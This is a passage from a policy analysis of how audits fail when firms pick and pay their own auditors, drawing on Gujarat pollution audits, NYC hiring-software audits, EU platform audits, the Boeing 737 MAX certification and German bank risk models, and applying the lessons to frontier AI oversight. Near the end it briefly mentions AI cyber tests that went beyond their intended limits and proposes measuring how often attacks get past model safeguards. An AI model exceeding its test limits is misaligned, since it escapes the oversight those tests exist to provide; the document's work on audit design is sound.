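Plants also polluted less under the new system. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the effect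 depends on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the new system as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but no randomly chosen group went without them. The researchers also thought the parts depended on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to seem lenient, because plants would still hire them.

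### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the back-checkers checked auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same outlets, typically ten days later. A regulator could have a second auditor check some claims about AI in a similar way. If the first auditor reports that an outside team attacked a model before its release, the second can ask for the team's records. If the first reports that the model answered 290 of 300 questions safely, the second can put the same questions to the same version, provided the developer has kept it, and should get a similar score.

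Having a second auditor repeat the first one's work is much less effective when the auditor has to judge whether a developer's safeguards reduce risk enough. Two competent auditors could honestly disagree, so a disagreement would not show that either had lied. A bonus for accuracy would then reward the first auditor for guessing the second's conclusion. Repeating the work also would not expose a test that was too easy, because the second auditor would get the same reassuring result.

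The audit markets also differ. Gujarat had dozens of firms competing on price for routine work, whereas frontier AI has a few specialist evaluators with reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market may have better incentives, but add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

Invited evaluators sometimes report unfavorable findings, as METR did after testing Anthropic's monitoring system. But Anthropic had agreed to the test, and a company with more to hide might have refused. Nobody appears to have run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on AI auditors, so the share of their reports that are false is unknown.

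### When suppliers pay for their own inspections

When large brands want to know about working conditions in their suppliers' factories, sometimes the brand pays for an inspection and sometimes the factory does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) compares the results of the two arrangements, using records from one large auditing firm. According to Human Rights Watch, the data covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006.

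Auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported fewer violations when the team had visited the factory before, when its members had less experience or training, and when they were all men. Because one firm conducted every audit, differences between audit firms cannot explain these results.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody randomly assigned who paid for each audit. Factories that commission their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed its problems since the team's last visit. But the study's range makes it harder to dismiss the Gujarat result as peculiar to one Indian state.

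Auditors can also hide a problem by leaving it out of the report. Some told Human Rights Watch that they had been asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. People who rely on the report then don't learn about a problem that the client knows about.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, one of the first laws to require outside audits of algorithms. Employers may use software that scores or selects job applicants only after an independent bias audit, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The employer hires the auditor, has the audit repeated every year and publishes a summary.

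The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and continue to use the tool.

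Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. The paper calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

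Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, a suspiciously good result. Auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, though the tools in the published audits may have been fair. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with two low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers had a motive not to publish, because a bad ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing was at most $547,500 a year.

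This evidence is more about employers than about auditors. Even an honest auditor cannot inform the public if the client can withhold the report.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered a larger collection of 116 audits by 11 auditors, published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Hired auditors therefore do record unfavorable ratios, and some clients publish them. This is consistent with the earlier count, because the 53% includes an audit with 20 ratios even if only one of them is below 0.8.

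The audits were often poor. In 16% of the audit reports, the auditor used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the law allows when there are too few records. Some of the test data were scores from a random number generator, which could not be used to measure how the tool treated people. One auditor gave "pass" marks even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

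Missing data on applicants' race or sex can easily change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 20 women whose sex nobody had recorded, it would have selected 45 of 120 women, and the ratio would be 0.75. In Gerchick and colleagues' data, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Under the most pessimistic assumption for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

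Most of these faults did not break the law. An auditor who follows weak rules can write a reassuring report without lying, which is one reason independence alone does not make an audit useful.

The city did little to catch the faults that broke the rules. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had examined published audits from 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller also tested the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached DCWP.

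Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and publication. Their firm, DCI, produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources, and did not promise to investigate the potential violations fully.

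### The audits of Europe's largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers much larger companies. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The platform chooses the auditor and must check that the auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter. For each legal obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Auditors have also issued "disclaimers", declining to give an opinion.

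The table shows the first two rounds of audits, using figures from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The percentages come from an analysis by the accountancy firm KPMG, which carries out some of these audits.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services due for an audit | 19 | 23 |
| Positive opinions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative opinions | 11% | 6% |
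| Services with at least one negative opinion | 18 | 19 of the 21 that had published |

The auditors found at least one violation at almost every company, which makes them look fairly independent at first, but many of their criticisms concerned specific duties that are easy to check. According to KPMG, 43% of the second-round reports contained a negative opinion on a rule about promptly telling users what the platform had decided and how to appeal.

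Auditors were much gentler where the law required judgement. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented procedure. For example, a platform must do an extra assessment before it launches a feature that could have a critical impact on these risks. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but did not say whether the platform should already have done one for a feature it had launched.

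Other reviews of the first round describe similar caution. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* criticises auditors for limited testing and reluctance to examine recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found significant problems in how auditors verified the data that platforms publish about themselves. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports that auditors judged all eight platforms in one comparison compliant with the duty on influencer advertising, although they interpreted it differently and checked it with varying rigour.

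These weaknesses don't prove that auditors were trying to please their clients. The law was new and had few benchmarks, so a careful auditor might have avoided firm judgements whoever was paying. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* notes that the work went almost entirely to KPMG, Deloitte and EY. These firms brought methods from financial auditing, which suit documents and internal controls better than an algorithm's effects on public debate.

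### When auditors decline to give an opinion

The percentages in the table add up to 100 without the disclaimers, so they appear to leave out the obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. In the first round, the European Commission had opened formal investigations into seven of the audited services, and KPMG found disclaimers on individual obligations at all seven. KPMG also counted two services whose auditors declined to give an overall opinion. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all declined to give an opinion on the systemic risk duties.

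Auditors who withheld opinions were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. It advised members to do so in many cases where the European Commission was investigating the obligation being audited, arguing that the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. As a result, auditors told the public least about the duties the Commission suspected platforms of violating.

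The social network X hired FTI Consulting, which did not follow this guidance. FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on the systemic risk duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising contributed to those risks. X also told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce that assessment.

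X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and replaced FTI with BDO for the second round. BDO belonged to the European Contact Group and gave no opinion where the Commission was investigating. X may have had other reasons for the change, and the DSA doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor. But of the 19 companies in both rounds, only X and AliExpress switched auditors, and X had received the harshest report on systemic risk. Other auditors very likely noticed that a harsh report could lose them a client.

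The Commission's own findings offer only a limited check on the auditors. By early 2026 it had opened 15 DSA investigations and concluded three, according to KPMG. Two ended with binding commitments from the company and one with a €120 million fine, which X received in December 2025 for transparency failures, including a misleading verification badge. X's auditor, FTI, had also criticised the company on obligations under investigation, so the auditor and the regulator at least broadly agreed that X was falling short. The Commission had not yet decided whether X had broken the systemic risk rules.

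There are too few decisions to calculate how often the auditors were right. The disclaimers make this even harder, because the auditors gave no opinion in many of the cases where a Commission decision could have confirmed or refuted one.

### Taking the choice away from the company

The evidence from Gujarat and from X suggests that a company that picks its own auditor can look for a more lenient one. Random assignment removes that option and also prevents officials from rewarding auditors they like. AI companies might object that a new auditor needs months to understand their systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits, where it takes time to learn a client's books. An AI auditor could serve for, say, three years, and the company would have no right to end the appointment early or choose the successor.

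Assigning auditors by lottery requires several qualified candidates. If only five organisations could audit a frontier developer and three had recently worked for it, the regulator would have to choose at random between the other two. Random assignment would then offer much less protection than it did in Gujarat, but neither auditor could secure the job by promising leniency.

Pooled fees stop a company from rewarding or punishing an auditor through its pay. A regulator could collect the money through a levy on developers and pay auditors a fixed rate. The rate must cover the work, because an underpaid auditor will be tempted to skip some of it. Pooling must also be combined with assigning auditors to companies, because an auditor on a fixed fee still wants clients if companies choose whom to hire. The current American plans leave both the choice of auditor and the payment to the company,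 although the FRONTIER Act would ban fees that depend on the result and the White House accord requires companies to hire outside auditors.

Mandatory rotation looks weaker on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were falsifying their reports. An auditor that must leave one plant still wants other plants to hire it, and a reputation for leniency helps. Rotation may still keep auditors from becoming too friendly with the people they inspect, as the supply-chain data suggest. A regulator could get some of that benefit, and preserve most of the audit firm's knowledge of the developer, by keeping the firm but changing the members of its team.

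### Back-checks and liability

Back-checks work partly through fear. Suppose a false report is worth $1 million to an auditor because it keeps a client. If the auditor cares only about money, it will lie unless

b × d × L > $1 million

where b is the chance of a back-check, d is the chance that the back-check exposes the lie, and L is what the auditor loses if caught, including future business. With the 20% rate of checks used in Gujarat and a measurement that always reveals the truth, L must be more than $5 million. If the truth is harder to establish and a back-check exposes only a quarter of lies, L must exceed $20 million. The regulator could instead keep the penalty at $5 million and check more than 80% of reports.

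A regulator of AI therefore needs more frequent checks, larger penalties or claims that are easier to verify. Making claims easier to verify is probably the cheapest option. The regulator could require auditors to keep their questions, transcripts and notes, and to state exactly which version they tested, so that a second team could repeat the work. If it received 24 audits a year and checked 20% of them, it would repeat parts of about five.

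There is some evidence that the mere possibility of a check improves reporting. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system had not expected back-checks, but those whose client had recently received one reported more accurately afterwards. The researchers treat this result as tentative.

Liability discourages false reports, but it also makes auditors more reluctant to say anything that someone might later dispute. If Albert is right about the disclaimers, this has already happened under the DSA. A law could reduce the problem by making auditors liable for fabricated evidence and concealed findings, but not for honest judgements that later prove wrong. It could also require auditors to give an opinion on the evidence available to them, even while the regulator is investigating. They could state that the regulator might have other evidence.

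None of these measures helps much if nobody acts on the reports. Gujarat's plants cleaned up mainly where they risked severe penalties. New York's employers could publish a poor ratio without having to fix the tool, and many could apparently skip publishing without consequences.

### Public auditors can fail too

Replacing hired auditors with officials would remove the commercial motive to please the company, but not every motive to overlook problems. Gujarat's court introduced private audits because state inspections seemed to have failed. The regulator then did not believe the audit reports, so it reviewed most of them only as a formality. In New York, DCWP had no clients to please, yet it found one problem where the Comptroller found 17.

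Officials may also want a particular answer. Wright and colleagues cite research that found official air-quality measurements were systematically biased where local politicians helped choose the monitors' locations. A government that depends on an AI company for military systems could similarly steer its testers away from that company's models.

A public auditor therefore also needs back-checks. New York's case suggests how they might work, because the Comptroller is a state official, DCWP is a city agency, and neither ordinarily supervises the other's budget or staff. For AI, a legislature's audit office or a university could repeat a random sample of a government laboratory's tests and publish the differences. It would need access to the same models, which most current laws and bills do not give to anyone outside the regulator and its chosen auditors.

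## What happened when regulators relied on firms' own assessments

Aircraft makers and large banks have long assessed parts of their own work for regulators. In both industries, the regulator must first approve the aircraft's design or the method the bank uses to calculate its risks. The frontier AI laws in California and New York require no such approval. If firms' own assessments misled regulators even where approval was required, AI regulators have reason to expect similar problems.

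### How the FAA delegates certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, issues a type certificate for a new aircraft design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built to that design. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, it lets a manufacturer's employees do much of the checking for both certificates. At Boeing, these employees are called authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they check a system against the agency's rules.

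Stein and colleagues classed aviation as an industry where the public body takes part in every audit task, though the FAA often does so by supervising Boeing's employees.

### How the assessment of the 737 MAX went wrong

In June 2012 Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

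*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of what followed. The staff collected about 600,000 pages of records during an 18-month investigation.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Four authorised representatives knew of the test; investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
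| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might need more certification work and pilot training | An authorised representative agreed to the plan; investigators found no evidence that the FAA heard about it |
| 2015–2016 | Authorised representatives asked what would happen if the sensor failed or if MCAS activated repeatedly | The representative who raised these concerns in 2016 did not pass them on |
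| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed | Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |

The simulator result mattered because federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result. The investigators accepted that not every omission listed in the table broke FAA rules, so a stricter inspector applying the same rules might not have found the problem.

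Boeing also failed to submit certification documents on the more powerful version of MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. Those engineers concentrated on parts they considered riskier, such as the larger engines and the landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

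The rules made this mistake easier to make. When a manufacturer changes an approved design, it has to show that the changed parts and the areas they affect are safe, but it doesn't have to do so for the rest of the aircraft. The FAA relies on the manufacturer to say which changes are significant (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*). After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and its own staff to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the procedure for approving design changes worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effect or how pilots would cope with them. Nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

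The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches or the movement of the tail. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

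The FAA responded by ordering new instructions for pilots, and the MAX continued to fly. In March 2019, another false sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A compliance audit could therefore have found no violations. The international reviewers similarly concluded that regulations are less likely to cover every situation as systems become more complex, so an aircraft that complies with every regulation may still be unsafe.

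### How much of the blame belongs to delegation

Boeing surveyed employees in 2016, while it was seeking approval for the MAX. Among the authorised representatives who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from one part of its testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money.

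The FAA's own staff also felt pressure. In a draft survey of its safety employees in 2020, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason colleagues didn't report them. Managers had sometimes overruled the FAA's technical experts and sided with Boeing, for example over the 787's lightning protection. Replacing Boeing's representatives with FAA officials would not have removed this pressure.

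Events after the crashes support the same view. The FAA did not delegate the decisions on whether the redesigned MAX met its rules, according to HSToday, and it cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The FAA also ran its own simulator tests of how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure, a question Boeing had earlier been silent about, but the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the tests.

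Aviation's overall record is the best argument for delegation. In October 2019, even after both MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Only one passenger had died on an American airline in more than ten years. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to this record, so it doesn't measure the effect of delegation. But it would be hard to explain if manufacturers' employees routinely approved dangerous designs. The review took no position on whether delegation was desirable in general, but called for better communication between manufacturers and the FAA.

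### What changed after the crashes

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who will act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees risk penalties. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on a critical design feature.

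Each of these rules addresses something that went wrong with MCAS. Other changes have taken longer. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one to update the rule on changes to approved designs.

The reform also set a deadline for new airliners to have a modern system that helps pilots prioritise warnings. The 737 lacks such a system, but Congress later exempted the remaining versions of the MAX, provided Boeing made other safety improvements across the fleet. The FAA certified one of these, the MAX 10, in October 2026, which triggered the new requirements (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

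The FAA has returned the inspection of finished aircraft to Boeing more gradually. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, describes the steps:

- In 2019, after the second crash, the FAA took over the final approval of every 737 MAX.
- In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of problems with production quality.
- In January 2024 a panel flew off a MAX in flight, and the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month. The limit had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026.
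- From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took weekly turns to carry out the final checks.
- In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, because both sets of inspectors had been reaching similar findings.

Alternating the checks was a sensible way to test whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the government's. It resembles the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, but Boeing knew in advance which weeks it would do the checks and that the FAA would compare the results. The method also suits finished aircraft better than new designs. Inspectors see many aircraft of the same type and compare each with an approved design, whereas the people who assessed MCAS had to imagine how a new system might fail.

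### When banks estimate their own risk

Banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Regulators set a minimum because governments often rescue failing banks, which tempts banks to take too much risk. Basel I (1988), the first international agreement on capital, based the minimum on broad categories of loan. A bank had to hold as much capital for a loan to a risky company as for one to a safe company in the same category, although the risky company paid more interest.

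The Basel II agreement, introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. A bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns that estimate into a "risk weight". The bank then multiplies the loan by the risk weight and by 8% to get the required capital. The table uses the basic Basel II formula for an unsecured loan of €1 million to a company, with standard values for everything except the probability of default.

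| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 114.9% | €92,000 |
| 1% | 92.3% | €74,000 |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | €56,000 |
| 0.25% | 49.5% | €40,000 |

If the true probability of default is 1% and the bank estimates 0.5%, it needs about a quarter less capital for the same loan. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so halving a low estimate cuts the required capital by a larger percentage than halving a high one. Under the older standard approach, which smaller banks still use, the risk weight for a company without a credit rating is 100%, and the bank needs €80,000 of capital regardless of its own estimate of the risk.

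In Germany, a bank had to submit a plan for moving its loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, and show that it had used each model internally for at least three years. Supervisors examined each model and delayed approval if they were dissatisfied. After approval, the bank had to check the model every year and correct it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults. This is a demanding form of management-based regulation, but many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors didn't have the staff to examine all the models at once.

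### What German banks reported

The gradual approval of models gave Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) an unusually good way to test, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, whether banks reported risk honestly. In Germany, 45 large banks adopted the new approach. While they waited for approval, they also had to report default probabilities for loans still under the standard approach, where the estimates did not affect required capital. The researchers could therefore compare what the same banks reported when a low estimate reduced their required capital and when it did not. The data covered loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012.

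| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate does not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Average risk weight from the banks' estimates | 49.0% | 59.0% |

Where banks' risk estimates affected how much capital they had to hold, banks reported less risk, but more of their borrowers defaulted. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier, although the researchers could calculate interest rates for only a small part of the sample. The researchers estimated that if banks had used actual default rates, required capital for the loans under the new approach would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

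These averages might reflect different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The bank whose required capital depended on its estimate gave a figure 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's, which would reduce the required capital by about 12.5% to 17.5% for a typical borrower.

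Banks also underestimated default risk most where they had most to gain. Banks with little spare capital gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. Estimates were furthest below actual default rates for the companies that seemed safest, where a small cut in the estimate lowers required capital the most.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. When a bank moved an existing borrower to the new approach, its estimate for that borrower did not change significantly. The error was greater for loans granted after the reform than for loans granted just before it. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. A bank could get this result without telling anyone to lie, for example by favouring borrowers whom its model rated as safer than they were. A supervisor would find such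 a bias harder to prove than a forged record.

The approved models' one advantage was better ranking of borrowers. Companies they rated as risky were more likely to default than companies they rated as safe. Supervisors had good reason to approve models that passed this test, but required capital depended on the size of the estimates as well as the ranking.

A 2014 study by Matthew Plosser and João Santos, which Behn and colleagues cite as confirming their findings, found a similar pattern in the United States. It compared the risk estimates of banks that had jointly lent to the same borrowers. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, and the difference could reach about one percentage point across a portfolio. As in the German comparison, the design is strong because the banks were judging the same borrowers.

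### Limiting what a bank can gain from its model

In 2017 the Basel Committee, in which supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, limited how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Under its "output floor", a bank's total risk-weighted loans and other assets must come to at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If all of a bank's loans were like the €1 million loan in the example, with an estimated default probability of 0.25%, the bank would have to hold €58,000 of capital for each loan instead of €40,000, and lowering its estimate further would not reduce that amount.

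The floor therefore works even if the supervisor cannot tell that an estimate is wrong. But it raises the requirement for a bank whose borrowers really are as safe as it estimates, and it doesn't stop a bank from lowering a high estimate to the floor. The EU has applied the floor since January 2025 and is raising it in steps, from 50% in the first year to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary exceptions. The United States has had a stricter limit since 2010, when Congress barred large banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement.

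Supervisors also run stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The US Federal Reserve collects detailed data from banks and calculates the losses with its own models. In the EU-wide tests, supervisors set the scenario, banks calculate the losses with their own models, and supervisors challenge the results. The European method needs fewer public resources, but it leaves banks free to make optimistic assumptions, as an AI developer could when running a test the regulator designed.

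### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers have incentives similar to those of Boeing and the German banks. Boeing expected more pilot training and certification work if it called MCAS new, and a bank that estimated its risk honestly had to hold more capital than one that understated it. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may face extra costs or a delay while its competitors go ahead. The German study suggests that a regulator should expect these incentives to produce some bias, even at firms where nobody sets out to deceive.

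AI oversight and aviation have a similar lack of information. The Lion Air flight that landed safely was the best warning of the first crash, but nobody was hurt and the log left out the most important facts. Under California's SB 53, a developer might not have to report a comparable near miss with an AI model. The FAA also needed better communication between its own offices, which a broader duty to report would not have provided.

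The FAA's limited expertise made both problems worse. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the international reviewers of the MAX found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design. Engineers in the FAA's Boeing oversight office also struggled to combine certification work with supervision, according to the Department of Transportation OIG. The EU's small evaluation unit for AI models could face the same difficulty with a newer technology.

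The industries differ most in how easily a regulator can find out that an assessment was wrong.

| | Aircraft design | Bank loans | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the assessment was wrong | Crashes and near misses | Defaults | Common faults in tests; for severe risks, incidents that may be rare, hidden or disputed |
| Time until the evidence appears | Often years | About a year | Days for common faults; possibly never for severe risks until a catastrophe happens |
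| Agreed standard | Detailed design rules, some of them out of date | A common formula | Few agreed standards |
| Approval in advance | Yes, for each design | Yes, for each model | Not in California or New York; the EU can restrict a model |

Banking is the easiest of these cases for a regulator to check, because thousands of companies borrow every year, some default, and the supervisor can compare the defaults with the banks' estimates. Even so, banks' estimates in Germany were too low in every year of the study. A regulator can't make the same comparison for the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, because there is no series of past cases. If a developer puts that risk at one in a million and the truth is one in a thousand, several years without a disaster would be poor evidence for either figure.

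The FAA could check MCAS against written rules, and the wrong assumptions could be identified afterwards. AI lacks settled standards, so a developer and a regulator may disagree about what counts as a dangerous result, as well as whether one occurred. A regulator that approved developers' assessments without such standards could give the public more confidence than the evidence supports.

AI is also easier to examine in some ways. A regulator with access to a model can repeat a developer's test thousands of times on the same system, usually without endangering anyone, although the AI Security Institute's cyber tests in 2026 went beyond their intended limits. The FAA can't fly a new airliner into thousands of emergencies, and a banking supervisor can't make a company borrow again to see whether it defaults.

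For common faults, a regulator of AI could therefore copy the German study's design. It could ask each developer to estimate before release how often a specified kind of attack would get past the model's safeguards, and then have outside testers try the same attacks. If a developer estimated 1% and the testers succeeded 4% of the time, the regulator would learn about both the model and how far to trust that developer's next estimate. Such comparisons might also improve reporting. In the German data, banks underestimated risk less for the few companies with public credit ratings, perhaps because they knew that supervisors could compare their figures with someone else's.

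Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system and later made it more powerful, but nobody reassessed the whole aircraft either time. The international reviewers wanted the FAA to judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft, including the people who fly and maintain it. An AI developer could similarly present an important change as a minor update to a model it has already assessed. A regulator could apply the same rule to AI updates, with more testing for those that give a model new abilities or more freedom to act on its own.
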